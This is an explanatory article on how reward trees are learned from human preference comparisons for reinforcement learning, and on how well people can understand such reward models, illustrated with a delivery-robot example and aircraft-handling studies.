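# Human comprehensibility of learned reward models and how it is measured

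## Reward models and what it means to understand one

A reward model is a function that scores an AI system's behaviour. Researchers fit it to human judgements, then train the system to score higher. This training uses reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. A programmer can write the reward for a board game by hand because winning is easy to define. Experts can tell when a car is driven well or a jet is flown well, but they cannot write a complete rule for either. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposes a research programme for such tasks, based on learning the reward function from interaction with the user and then optimising it with reinforcement learning.

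Errors in the learned reward function carry over into the agent's behaviour. Most reward models are neural networks, which *Reward Learning with Trees* (Bewley, Lawry and colleagues, 2022) criticises as hard for people to scrutinise. Some researchers have therefore built reward models that a person can read. Showing that readers also understand these models requires separate evidence.

### Rewards, returns and policies

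At each step, an agent is in some state, takes an action and arrives in a new state. A reward function assigns a number to that step. A trajectory is one recorded sequence of states and actions, and its return is the sum of the rewards along it. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average return across random outcomes.

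Many systems also discount future rewards by multiplying the reward at step t by γ^t, where γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. The example below leaves out discounting except where it matters.

### A delivery robot's reward tree

A decision tree uses a series of yes-or-no questions to lead each case to an end point, called a leaf. In a reward tree, each leaf has one reward value. *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (Bewley and Lecue, 2021) proposed learning such trees from human feedback.

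For example, a robot might carry parcels through an office building. The first question in its tree is whether a person is nearer than 1 m. If so, the step falls in leaf A. If not, the second question is whether the robot's speed is under 0.2 m/s. If so, the step falls in leaf B. If not, the third question is whether the speed is under 1.5 m/s, and the step falls in leaf C if it is and leaf D if it isn't. The table gives the leaf values and two ten-step trajectories, X and Y.

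| Leaf | When a step falls in it | Reward | Steps in X | Steps in Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A person is nearer than 1 m | −5 | 1 | 0 |
| B | Nobody near, speed under 0.2 m/s | −1 | 2 | 4 |
| C | Nobody near, speed from 0.2 to under 1.5 m/s | +2 | 7 | 6 |
| D | Nobody near, speed 1.5 m/s or more | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| | **Return** | | **7** | **8** |

The return of X is 7 × 2 − 2 × 1 − 5 = 7, and that of Y is 6 × 2 − 4 × 1 = 8. Anyone can look up the reward for any step. *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour* (2023) recommends reward trees for this reason. They can express more than a linear formula, and unlike in a neural network, the decisions that lead to each reward can be traced.

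### Learning from preference labels

The numbers in the leaves are derived from human judgments of trajectories. Asking people to score each trajectory on a fixed scale works badly, because their sense of the scale tends to drift as they go. Bewley and colleagues cite experiments in which people found it easier to say which of two things was better than to score each one, and did so more consistently. A judgment about which of two trajectories is better is called a preference label.

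To get from labels to rewards, researchers need an assumption about how people choose. The usual one adapts a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Where G is the return,

P(Y preferred to X) = 1 / (1 + exp((G(X) − G(Y)) / β)).

The temperature β sets how noisy the choices are. When it is near zero, the model predicts that people almost always choose the trajectory with the higher return. When it is very high, the predicted choice is close to a coin toss. With returns of 7 and 8 and a temperature of 1, the predicted probability that a person picks Y is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73.

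Fitting runs the other way. An algorithm searches for the rewards that make the labels people actually gave as probable as possible, which usually means minimising the negative log-likelihood. If a person picks Y, this pair adds −ln 0.73 = 0.31 to the loss, and if the person picks X it adds 1.31. (For a tree, the algorithm has to find the questions as well as the leaf values.)

A label constrains the leaf values only through the difference between the two trajectories' returns. If each leaf's letter stands for its reward, the difference between Y and X is 2B − C − A, which here equals 1. Suppose people chose Y more often than the formula predicts, so that the difference should be 2. Lowering A to −6, lowering C to +1, or raising B to −0.5 would each produce that difference. Leaf D is not in the sum because neither trajectory enters it, so no number of labels on this pair can correct its value.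 Comparisons of other trajectories narrow the choice, but *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) shows that several reward functions can fit the same data equally well even when the data are infinite.

The formula also assumes that people compare total rewards, and they may not. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) found that human choices fit better with a model based on regret, which is roughly how far a piece of behaviour falls short of the best the agent could have done. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) describes two short trajectories that both total −2. The summed-reward formula predicts no preference between them, but one involves much worse decisions, and the authors suspect that most readers would prefer the other. Summed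 reward is still the most common assumption, which *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) attributes to its simplicity and the amount of research that already builds on it. A leaf value in the robot's tree may therefore partly reflect how good a decision looked to the labellers, and only partly what they thought the step was worth.

### Why simple leaves do not make a simple objective

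The robot's tree differs from a decision tree that classifies loan applications as accepted or refused. Each application reaches one leaf, and that leaf is the answer. A leaf in a reward tree gives the reward for a single step, but the agent is trained on total reward over many steps, and its own actions determine which leaves it visits.

The robot will sometimes pass close to people despite the −5 in leaf A, although someone reading that leaf might reasonably expect it to keep its distance. Suppose a person blocks a corridor. The robot can wait until the way is clear, or it can squeeze past within a metre, which takes one step. Each step of waiting earns −1 instead of the +2 for driving freely, so it is 3 worse. Squeezing past earns −5, so it is 7 worse. The best policy therefore waits if the person will move within two steps and squeezes past if the wait would be three steps or longer.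 No leaf contains that threshold. Nothing in the tree refers to parcels either, so a robot that circles an empty lobby at 1 m/s earns +2 a step for as long as it keeps going.

Specialists make this mistake too. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, asked 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning to write a reward for an agent on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent was supposed to spend as many steps as possible without hunger, but could eat only when it was not thirsty. The reward consisted of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. In 53% of cases, the best policy under the participant's numbers failed at the task in at least some layouts of the grid. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for hungry but not thirsty,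 −0.35 for thirsty but not hungry, and −1 for both. The best policy under these numbers is to stand at the water and drink forever, even though the ranking looks sensible. Most participants (83%) had weighed the states one by one like this, and only about 30% mentioned rewards adding up.

Those participants were writing a reward. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) used the same grid to test something closer to reading one. It showed 11 practitioners two reward functions at a time, along with an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories, and asked which function suited the expert's preferences. Working from the functions themselves, participants picked the one that trained the better agent 65% of the time, and 55% of them did no better than chance. They chose correctly 93% to 95% of the time when they also saw a score for how closely each function's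 ranking of the trajectories agreed with the expert's. The percentages are rough with only 11 people, but the functions were short and fully visible, so length or missing information can hardly explain the failures.

Chance makes the totals even harder to judge. In a toy example from Muslimani and colleagues, a safe car journey has a return of 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. A policy that crashes on one trip in ten has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. That is higher than the return for staying parked, although a person would probably prefer to stay parked.

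Discounting can reverse a ranking without any change to the tree. Suppose X spends its seven steps in C first, then its two in B, and makes the close pass last, while Y spends six steps in C and then four in B. With γ = 0.9, the returns become about 7.59 for X and 7.54 for Y. X now ranks higher because its encounter with the person comes late enough to count for less.

The scale of the numbers is also arbitrary. Multiplying every leaf by ten leaves the order of all policies unchanged, so −5 does not measure an amount of harm. Even the probability of 0.73 stays the same if the temperature also rises tenfold, because the formula depends only on the ratio of reward to temperature. Adding a constant, however, can change the order when trajectories differ in length. If every leaf goes up by 1, X and Y both gain 10 and the difference between them stays the same. But a third trajectory that finishes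 the delivery in five steps, all of them in C, returns 10 under the original tree and beats Y. After the change it returns 15 and loses to Y, which returns 18. Bewley and colleagues warn that where an episode can end early, positive rewards encourage an agent to prolong it and negative ones encourage the agent to cut it short. They constrain all the leaves of a tree to share one sign, partly for that reason and partly because they find mixed signs awkward to compare by eye, though they describe the latter as an anecdotal impression.

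Potential shaping is another change that can make a reward model much harder to read without changing its objective. It assigns every state s a number Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Along a trajectory, these additions cancel except for a term that depends only on the starting state, which the agent cannot influence. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (Jenner and Gleave, 2022) starts with a grid where one goal square gives a reward of 1 and every other square gives 0, then adds shaping based on distance from the goal. The ranking of policies stays the same, but the map of rewards becomes much harder to understand.

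### Predictive fidelity, explanation fidelity and comprehension

Claims that a reward model is "interpretable" often run together three quantities that researchers measure in different ways.

Predictive fidelity is how well the reward model reproduces the judgements it was learned from. If people label 100 pairs of robot trajectories and the tree gives the higher return to the trajectory they chose in 90 pairs, it predicts the direction of preference 90% of the time. In many experiments, researchers use a known reward function, called an oracle, to label the pairs instead of people. They can then compare the learned rewards directly with the true ones.

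A reward model can predict rewards accurately without having learned the right rule. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) describes a neural network trained on the true rewards of a grid game in which the agent gets 1 for reaching a goal block and 0 otherwise. The network matched those rewards closely, but it did so by outputting 1 whenever no goal block was visible. This rule worked only because the agent covers the block when it arrives. When the grid had a second goal, the network's outputs were badly wrong. Agents trained on the faulty reward still did almost as well as agents trained on the true one in both versions of the game. Michaud et al. point out that this would not hold if the grid contained an object that deleted all the goals, since an agent trained there would go straight to that object.

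Better prediction does not always produce a better agent, either. In two of the three aircraft tasks that Bewley and colleagues simulated, their trees predicted the direction of preferences more accurately than neural networks did, but the agents trained on the trees were no better than those trained on the networks.

Explanation fidelity is how closely a simplified account of a reward model matches the model's own outputs. It does not involve human judgements. Suppose an engineer summarises the robot's tree in three lines: −5 near a person, −1 when nearly stationary, +2 otherwise. The summary agrees with the tree on all twenty steps of X and Y, but at 2 m/s in an empty corridor it gives +2 where the tree gives −2. A fidelity figure therefore means little without the cases on which it was measured, and the missing cases may be the dangerous ones. Michaud and colleagues prefer to analyse the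 reward function itself because a simplified copy may lack the original's failure modes.

Comprehension is what a person can correctly do with the model after seeing it, such as predicting a score or spotting a wrong rule. It depends on the reader and the task, so it can't be established from the model alone. A person can fully understand a tree that reproduces human preferences badly. Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, divide comprehension into feature understanding, which is knowing which features a reward uses and how much each one matters, and policy understanding, which is knowing what behaviour the reward favours. They warn that people may take in every feature and weight and still be unable to turn them into a plan. Sanneman (2023), in *Transparent Value Alignment*, later found the same split in data from an experiment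 with people, where agreement between human and agent had one component for features and another for policies. In the corridor example, a reader who can recite all four leaf values has full feature understanding of the tree but may not know that the robot will wait for two steps and no longer.

### Readable by construction or explained afterwards

Some reward models, such as the delivery robot's tree, are readable by design. The text a person reads is the function that trains the agent, so explanation fidelity is perfect as long as the reader sees all of it. *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?* (2023) applies the idea to visual tasks, with a tree that breaks each reward prediction into a finite number of routing decisions.

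The alternative is post hoc explanation, in which researchers explain a trained model without changing it. Michaud and colleagues used saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image to which the reward is most sensitive, and then tested their guesses on invented inputs, such as a grid with no goal. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) compares an agent's trajectory with an altered one so that the difference in outcome can show what the reward depends on. The paper reports that these pairs are informative but do not give a perfect understanding of the reward, and it leaves testing with human users to future work.

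A decision tree can be the reward model itself or an explanation of another one. Jacob Russell and Eugene Santos fitted trees to existing reward functions, so their trees are explanations, with all the risks of a simplified copy. Jenner and Gleave tried to avoid those risks by searching among all the potential-shaped versions of a reward for the simplest one, which looks different but keeps the original order of policies. Their method recovered something close to the simple original from rewards they had shaped by hand. When they applied it to grid rewards learned from preference comparisons, the output was still noisy and hard to read, which suggested to them that the learning had gone wrong and that no equivalent simple reward existed.

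### What a reader needs to know

How much of a reward model a person must understand depends on what they want to do with it. Sanneman likewise starts with the user's role and context when designing explanations.

An auditor wants to find faults in a reward model before anyone deploys an agent trained on it. The auditor could train an agent and watch it instead of examining the reward model, but Jenner and Gleave note that this is expensive and that a bad result doesn't show whether the reward or the training was at fault. Michaud and colleagues add that objectives may be simpler than the behaviour that serves them. They use an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a visitor to a strange city cannot predict a single turn a friend will take on the drive to the airport but knows where the drive will end. An auditor of the robot's tree needs to know all four leaves, including D, which neither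 X nor Y visits, and has to work out what behaviour the totals encourage.

To teach the agent, a person needs a narrower kind of understanding. In the setting that Sanneman and Shah study, only the human knows the true reward and the agent tries to infer it, so the human teaches best by knowing where the agent's current version differs from the true one. A building manager who wants the robot to wait up to ten steps for a person to move needs to see that A is far too mild. With B and C unchanged, A would have to fall below −28. Labels that compare long waits with close passes would push it lower.

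People who share the corridor with the robot mostly want to predict what it will do. They need to know the two-step limit on how long it will wait, but the leaf values are of little use to them. Even a correct understanding of the reward only lets them predict how a well-trained agent would behave, and an imperfectly trained one can behave differently.

Contesting a score requires the least knowledge of the tree and the most detail about one trajectory. Bewley and colleagues suggest that a reward tree could grade the flights of human pilots and give a rationale for each grade. If people drove the office's delivery robot and were graded with the same tree, a driver who scored 7 where a colleague scored 8 would need to learn that a single step within a metre of someone had lowered the score by 5 points. The driver could then object that this person had walked up to the robot, which the tree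 does not check.

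## How a reward tree is learned from human comparisons

A neural network can learn from preference labels by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that makes the labels more probable. An ordinary decision tree can't be trained this way, because moving a threshold slightly, say from 0.20 to 0.21 m/s, usually leaves every recorded step in the same leaf and the loss unchanged. When a step does change leaf, the loss jumps. There are also far too many possible trees to try each one.

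Researchers have found two ways around the problem. Bewley and Lecue build the tree in stages, solving a simpler problem at each stage. Bewley and colleagues later refined this method. Akansha Kalra and Daniel Brown, in *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, replace the tree's yes-or-no questions with graded ones so that gradient descent can train it.

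### Estimating a return for each trajectory

The staged method first estimates a return for each trajectory as a whole, ignoring what happens inside it. Trajectories that people preferred more often should get higher estimates. The refined version adjusts the estimates by gradient descent to make the labels as probable as possible under the Bradley–Terry formula. This ranks two trajectories even if nobody compared them directly, provided that a chain of other comparisons links them. Without such a chain the solution is not unique, so Bewley and Lecue select pairs so that the chain always exists.

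Their original version used an older model by Louis Thurstone, which has a normal curve instead of the Bradley–Terry model's logistic one. Each label was the probability that one trajectory was better than another, and the program converted it into a distance between their returns. A label of 1 converts into an infinite distance, so the program has to lower it slightly first. Lowering it to 0.99 gives a distance of 2.33 and lowering it to 0.9 gives 1.28, so the distance depends on an arbitrary setting. *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bewley, Lawry and Richards, 2023) switched to the Bradley–Terry model, partly to avoid this step and partly for consistency with other research.

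The change reversed an earlier decision by Bewley and Lecue, who had tried Bradley–Terry and found that most trajectories received estimates close to zero while a few received estimates several orders of magnitude larger. A single mistaken label could also reorder the whole ranking. Bewley and colleagues report, however, that the refined method gives similar results with either model. This is probably because the earlier algorithms estimate strengths whose ratios determine the probabilities, while the refined method estimates the logarithms of those strengths, which are more evenly spread.

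### Sharing a return among the leaves

The next task is to find a reward for each leaf of a given tree. A preference label covers a whole trajectory and does not identify the step that the labeller liked or disliked. Bewley and Lecue assume that every step contributed equally. A ten-step trajectory with an estimated return of 8 therefore passes a share of 0.8 to each of its steps. The reward of a leaf is the average share of all the steps that fall in it:

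r_l = Σ_i n_il (g_i / T_i) / Σ_i n_il

Here g_i is the estimated return of trajectory i, T_i is its number of steps, and n_il is the number of those steps in leaf l.

Suppose two ten-step trajectories have estimated returns of 8 and 2, or 0.8 and 0.2 per step. A leaf that holds six steps of the better trajectory and two of the worse one gets a reward of (6 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.2) / 8 = 0.65. If the other twelve steps all fall in another leaf, that leaf gets a reward of (4 × 0.8 + 8 × 0.2) / 12 = 0.4.

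This simple rule makes rewards traceable. Anyone who doubts the 0.65 can list the eight steps behind it, see which trajectories they came from, and look up the comparisons that gave those trajectories their returns. Bewley and colleagues did this with a tree for a simulated jet that chases another jet. One leaf covered flight below an altitude of 50 and had a very low reward. It held 30 steps from four trajectories. In all 49 labels that compared a trajectory in this leaf with one in the neighbouring leaf, the oracle had preferred the trajectory that stayed out of the low-altitude leaf. Nobody can trace a neural network's output this way, because each label may have changed every weight.

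However, averaging shrinks the difference between the two returns. With leaf rewards of 0.65 and 0.4, the better trajectory has a return of 6 × 0.65 + 4 × 0.4 = 5.5 under the tree, and the worse one has 4.5. The order is right and the total is still 10, but the gap has shrunk from 6 to 1 because each leaf mixes steps from both trajectories, which pulls the two leaf rewards towards each other.

Leaf rewards of 1.4 and −0.1 would reproduce the returns of 8 and 2 exactly. Bewley and Lecue tried fitting the leaves this way, by least squares, but abandoned it because the results were brittle. For example, suppose the first leaf held just one step of the better trajectory, and the second leaf held all the other steps from both trajectories. The exact fit would be 6.2 for the first leaf and 0.2 for the second, so a single step would make the first leaf by far the more rewarding one for the agent.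 Averaging would give the same leaves 0.8 and about 0.48.

They also tried TrueSkill, a system Microsoft developed to rate video-game players from team results, treating leaves as players and trajectories as teams. It gave plausible rewards for a fixed tree, but growing a tree was impractical because TrueSkill had to be rerun from scratch for every candidate question, and each run took seconds.

Equal shares also fail to separate what people liked from what happened to accompany it. In one of Bewley and Lecue's tasks, an agent had to cross a maze to reach food. Most of the recorded trajectories that reached the top third of the maze went on to the food, so the learned tree gave a high reward to the whole top third. The same problem arises if a labeller rejects a ten-step delivery run because of one near miss. All ten steps get the same low share, and the nine harmless ones get a higher reward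 only if similar steps also appear in runs that people liked. Labellers may well judge this way. Bewley and Lecue point to the peak-end rule, a psychological finding that people give extra weight to the most intense moments of an experience and to its end. To reduce the effect, they showed each pair of videos side by side on a continuous loop.

When people compare single options instead of behaviour over time, there is no return to divide among steps. *DT-PBO* (2025) learns decision trees directly from pairwise comparisons of this kind. It is designed for preferential Bayesian optimisation, which searches for the option a person likes best by asking them to compare candidates, and it has its own rules for choosing which options to compare and for estimating leaf values.

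### Giving every leaf the same sign

Bewley and colleagues shift the estimated returns so that either the lowest or the highest is zero, which gives all the leaf rewards the same sign. They also rescale the estimates to a standard spread, a step omitted here. In the example with returns of 8 and 2, setting the lowest to zero gives returns of 6 and 0, and leaf rewards of 0.45 and 0.2. Setting the highest to zero gives returns of 0 and −6, and leaf rewards of −0.15 and −0.4.

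The leaves differ by 0.25 in every case. When they share a sign, readers don't have to weigh gains against losses, but the sign doesn't show whether people liked what happens in a leaf. The leaf at −0.15 is the better of the two even though its reward is negative. Bewley and colleagues used negative rewards for a landing task, where ending early usually means success, and positive rewards for two tasks of fixed length.

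### Choosing the questions

The program starts from a tree with a single leaf and adds one question at a time. Each candidate question compares one feature with a threshold, such as "is the speed under 0.2 m/s?" The thresholds are the midpoints between neighbouring values in the recorded data. With 200 trajectories of 20 steps and 30 features, there can be almost 120,000 candidates for the first question alone. The program scores them all, keeps the best and repeats the search in the enlarged tree. The search is greedy, meaning that it takes the best immediate improvement without looking ahead.

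The original method scored each question by variance. It gave every step a share of its trajectory's return and chose the question that sorted the steps into groups with the most similar shares within each group. This is the standard way to grow regression trees, so fast software for it already exists. But grouping similar shares does not guarantee that the tree predicts people's preferences correctly, so the refined method chooses the question that leaves the enlarged tree with the fewest wrongly predicted preference labels.

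The two scores can disagree. Suppose the delivery robot makes three ten-step runs, U, V and W, with estimated returns of 9, 8 and 1. People preferred U to V, U to W and V to W. A tree with one leaf gives all three runs the same return, and since a tie counts as a wrong prediction, it gets all three labels wrong. Its squared error, which measures how much the shares vary within the leaves, is 3.8. The table compares two possible first questions.

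| Question | "Yes" steps in U, V, W | Squared error left | Returns of U, V, W under the tree | Labels wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a person nearer than 1 m? | 0, 0, 10 | 0.05 | 8.5, 8.5, 1 | 1 |
| Is the speed at least 0.8 m/s? | 6, 5, 4 | 3.71 | 6.11, 6.00, 5.89 | 0 |

The variance score selects the question about people, which explains why W was so much worse but cannot separate U from V. Counting wrong labels selects the question about speed, which gets every comparison right, but only by a tiny margin. With only these three labels, the tree would then stop growing because no wrong predictions would remain, and it would contain no question about people. A larger set of labels makes this less likely, but a count of correct predictions still does not measure how strongly the data support each one.

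In the aircraft tasks, trees grown by counting wrong labels did better on most measures than trees grown using variance. Bewley and colleagues also tried a score based on the probability of the labels, which takes margins into account. It was far slower to compute and more prone to overfitting, or fitting chance patterns in the data.

A greedy search can also miss features that matter only in combination. For example, people might prefer fast runs when the parcel holds documents and slow runs when it holds glass. If asking about speed alone or contents alone doesn't reduce the number of wrong labels, the program adds neither question. Bewley and colleagues list better search methods among the improvements their approach needs.

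Each question in the tree is restricted to one feature so that people can understand it. Methods for training trees by gradient descent already existed, but Bewley and colleagues rejected them in the aircraft work because the resulting questions combine many features. A person can picture "speed under 0.2 m/s" but would struggle with "0.7 × speed − 0.4 × distance + 0.2 × turning rate above 0.1". The drawback is that a tree needs a series of single-feature questions to approximate a boundary that depends on speed and distance together.

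### Pruning

In the aircraft experiments, a tree can grow to up to 100 leaves. The program then removes questions one at a time, merging the two leaves under each. At every step, it removes the question whose loss leaves the fewest wrong labels, and it continues until one leaf remains. From this series of trees, it keeps the one that best balances wrong labels against number of leaves, using a per-leaf penalty that the designer sets.

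Pruning can shorten a tree even with no penalty, because a question that helped when the program added it may become redundant after later questions are added. The final trees had about 20 leaves. A shorter tree is easier to read, and Bewley and colleagues cite evidence that smaller reward models are also less likely to reward something that only coincidentally matches what people care about.

### What the aircraft-handling work changed

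The agent produces the trajectories while it is still learning. In the aircraft work, the agent flies once, an oracle compares the flight with a few earlier ones, the program updates the tree, and the agent flies again using the new rewards. With 1,000 labels and 200 flights, each flight adds about five comparisons. The table lists the main changes to the original method.

| Part of the method | Original version | Aircraft version | Reason for the change |
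|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated returns | Thurstone's model, least squares | Bradley–Terry, gradient descent | No need to adjust extreme labels |
| Score for a new question | Variance of the shares | Number of wrong labels | Closer to the goal of predicting preferences |
| Updating the tree | Continue from the current tree | Regrow from a single leaf | Poor early questions became locked in |
| The agent | Learns from trial and error alone | Plans with a learned model of flight | Far fewer practice flights |

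The new agent searches for a good sequence of actions ten steps ahead, takes the first action and then plans again. On one task, the older type of agent needed about 50,000 flights to match what the new one achieved in 200, and took nine hours instead of less than one. Bewley and colleagues point out that with the older agent, a person giving the labels would have to set aside more than a working day and spend most of it waiting.

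Under the original method, a person can follow how the tree changes during training. In one of Bewley and Lecue's runs, a leaf kept the same boundaries from the second batch of labels onwards while its reward estimate grew steadily more certain. Elsewhere in the same tree, the program split a leaf, merged it again and then split it at a different threshold. If the program instead regrows the tree from scratch at each update, any question can change or disappear. Bewley and colleagues report that the questions still tend to settle down, because each new batch of labels is a smaller share of the total.

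The aircraft version also dropped an estimate that could help an auditor, the variance of each leaf's reward. Bewley and Lecue had used this variance to select comparisons, favouring trajectories that looked promising or uncertain. The later version selects comparisons at random.

### Differentiable decision trees

A differentiable decision tree sends each step down both branches of every question, with a probability for each. In Kalra and Brown's simplest version, the probability of going left is

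p(x) = σ(β(w · x + b))

where x is the list of inputs, w is a list of weights, b is an offset and β sets how sharp the question is. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. To find the probability of reaching a leaf, the program multiplies the probabilities along the path to it. The tree's soft output is the average of all the leaf rewards, weighted by these probabilities.

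A small change to a weight now changes the output slightly, so gradient descent can train the questions and the leaves together. Each trajectory's return is the sum of its soft outputs, and the training loss is the negative log-likelihood under the Bradley–Terry formula with temperature 1.

This approach doesn't need a separate estimate of each trajectory's return or assume that every step contributes an equal share of it. Training gives credit to the steps that best explain the labels as a whole. However, it loses the record of where each leaf's reward came from, which equal shares provide. A leaf reward of 0.65 in the staged method comes from eight identifiable steps, whereas the same number in a differentiable tree results from many small adjustments, each of which depended on the rest of the tree at the time.

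Training every question at once can be unstable, because a change near the top alters which cases reach the questions below. *Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees* (2025) reports that growing the tree gradually removed this instability and made better use of a given number of questions, since the tree could grow deeper in some places than in others. The paper's trees imitate a heating controller's policy, so it does not show that gradual growth works for reward trees.

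Kalra and Brown tested two kinds of leaf. For a multi-class leaf, the designer lists the permitted rewards, such as 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the leaf learns a probability for each. If those probabilities are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the leaf's average reward is 2.0, but its most likely reward is 3. For an interpolation leaf, the designer gives only a minimum and a maximum, and the leaf learns a point between them. If the limits are 0 and 3 and the learned weight on the maximum is 0.75, the reward is 2.25.

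The interpolation leaves were easier to read as well as more flexible. In a game on a grid of handwritten digits from 0 to 3, where the true reward was the value of the digit, the multi-class leaves did not specialise, and their most likely values were all either 0 or 3. The interpolation leaves came close to the four true rewards. Kalra and Brown allowed only rewards of zero or more in all their experiments, so readers of their trees never have to compare positive and negative leaves either.

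### Soft and hard outputs

A soft output depends on every leaf, so nobody can trace it to one short list of answers. Kalra and Brown therefore also use a hard output, which is the reward from the most probable leaf alone.

The soft and hard outputs can differ a lot even in a tree with one question. Suppose the question is whether the delivery robot is within 1 m of its destination, with a reward of 1 for yes and 0 for no. If the probability of yes is 0.6, the soft output is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6, while the hard output is 1.

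The soft and hard outputs can rank trajectories differently. Suppose the probability of yes is σ(4(1 − d)), where d is the distance to the destination in metres. This is about 0.6 at 0.9 m and about 0.97 at 0.1 m. A robot that stops at 0.9 m for ten steps gets a soft return of 6.0 and a hard return of 10. A robot that spends three steps far away and then seven at 0.1 m gets a soft return of 6.8 and a hard return of 7, so it ranks higher on the soft output but lower on the hard one. Because training fits the soft output, the hard version can contradict labels that the fitted model predicts correctly.

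The hard path is the true source of the agent's reward if the agent trains on hard outputs, but only a simplified copy, with imperfect explanation fidelity, if it trains on soft ones. Designers have a reason to prefer soft outputs, which rise smoothly as the robot approaches the door, while the hard output stays at 0 until 1 m and then jumps to 1. Kalra and Brown report that hard outputs seem to hurt training on more complex tasks.

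Deeper trees can also mislead readers, because following the more likely branch at each question may not lead to the most likely leaf. Suppose the top question sends a step left with probability 0.6. The next question on the left divides it 0.55 to 0.45, and the next question on the right divides it 0.9 to 0.1. The four leaves then have probabilities of 0.33, 0.27, 0.36 and 0.04. Following the more likely branches leads to the leaf with 0.33, on the left, but the hard output comes from the leaf with 0.36, on the right. The hard output also does not show that this leaf has little more than a third of the total probability.

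### Questions about images

The staged method needs a list of measured features, which a video game does not supply. In Kalra and Brown's experiments with Atari games, each input is a stack of four 84 × 84 pixel screen frames, or 28,224 numbers. A question about one pixel would mean little, so each question in the tree uses a small image filter followed by a weighted sum. The tree still has few questions and few leaves, but its questions do not refer to named features.

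Kalra and Brown use synthetic traces to find out which features affect a question's routing. They sort many recorded game states by the probability that the question sends them left. A reader then compares the states at the two ends of the sequence and guesses what distinguishes them. For the Atari games, they show only the two extremes. For the smaller digit images, they also draw heatmaps by starting from a blank image, switching each pixel on and off, and recording how much the routing probability changes.

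In a tree for the digits 0 to 9, the traces suggest that the top question separates upright shapes from rounded ones. Digits such as 2, 3, 4 and 8 can take either branch, depending on the handwriting. But "upright" is the reader's interpretation, and the weights may respond to another property that upright digits share. If two properties always appear together in the recorded states, a trace cannot show which one the weights respond to. Kalra and Brown also found this tree hard to interpret in detail at its depth of four questions.

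Two of the tree's four leaves were found to be unreachable while traces were being prepared for the game Breakout. The tree was trained again with a penalty that favors questions that send half of their cases each way. For a question that sends a fraction a of its cases to the left, the penalty is proportional to −0.5 ln a − 0.5 ln(1 − a). This expression has its lowest value, about 0.69, at an even split.

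The penalty makes the tree use all its leaves, but it also discourages questions about rare events. The low-altitude leaf in the jet example held 30 of about 4,000 recorded steps. A question that separated those 30 steps from the rest would have a penalty of 2.45, although an auditor would probably want to see it more than any other. The penalty also did not reliably make the trees more readable. When Kalra and Brown applied it to the digit trees with multi-class leaves, the heatmaps became blotchy and harder to interpret.

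The questions in a differentiable tree can be unreadable even when the inputs have names, because each question may weigh every input. *Improving the Intrinsic Interpretability of Differentiable Decision Trees through Euclidean Feature-Concentration Regularisation* (2026) adds a penalty that pushes each question to depend mainly on a few inputs. This makes the questions more like the single-feature questions of the staged method. The trees in that paper are policies, not reward models.

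### Who chooses the features

A staged reward tree can split only on features that someone has defined. For the jets, Bewley and colleagues consulted engineers with experience in aerospace simulation and control. Each step of flight consists of 78 numbers: 37 for the state before, 4 for the controls and 37 for the state after. The team turned these into 30 features, including altitude, the distance between the jets and g-force. They wanted enough features to cover all three tasks without giving the learning algorithm too much guidance.

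Good features shorten the tree. One of the 30 is the angle between the direction a jet points and the direction of the other jet, and a single question about this angle replaces many about coordinates. But such features move some of the complexity into their definitions. Another feature is the left-right offset between the jets from the second jet's point of view, and a reader who doesn't know whose left and right it uses will misread a rule that looks simple.

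The aircraft experiments could not show what happens when an important feature is missing. The oracles' rewards used only features from the list of 30, so the right ones were always available, though the algorithm still had the difficult task of finding them among the others. Real pilots may care about something that is not on the list.

Suppose people dislike it when the delivery robot drives up to someone but do not mind when someone walks up to the robot, and no feature records who approached whom. The leaf for "a person is nearer than 1 m" holds 30 steps from disliked runs, with a share of 0.2 each, and 10 steps from harmless runs, with a share of 0.8 each. Its reward is (30 × 0.2 + 10 × 0.8) / 40 = 0.35. Both kinds of step receive this reward, so the robot loses reward for standing still while someone passes.

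If the list of features includes speed, the program may split the leaf on speed, because the robot is usually moving when it approaches a person. The split improves the predictions, and the reader sees a sensible rule about slowing down near people. But the rule fails when someone steps in front of a moving robot. The tree does not show this gap, and a short list of familiar features can make the rule look complete.

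The leaf variance in Bewley and Lecue's original method offers a partial check for missing features. In this example, the shares in the leaf have a standard deviation of 0.26, which is large relative to a reward of 0.35 and suggests that the leaf mixes unlike cases. However, equal sharing also produces wide variation, since good and bad trajectories pass through many of the same situations. An auditor can therefore use high variance to choose which leaves to inspect, but it doesn't show that a feature is missing.

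Adding every available feature is risky because the more features there are, the more likely one is to match the labels by coincidence. Several of the jet features also overlap, such as distance and horizontal distance. When two features rise and fall together in the data, the program may use either one, and the reader cannot tell from the tree whether the other would have worked as well.

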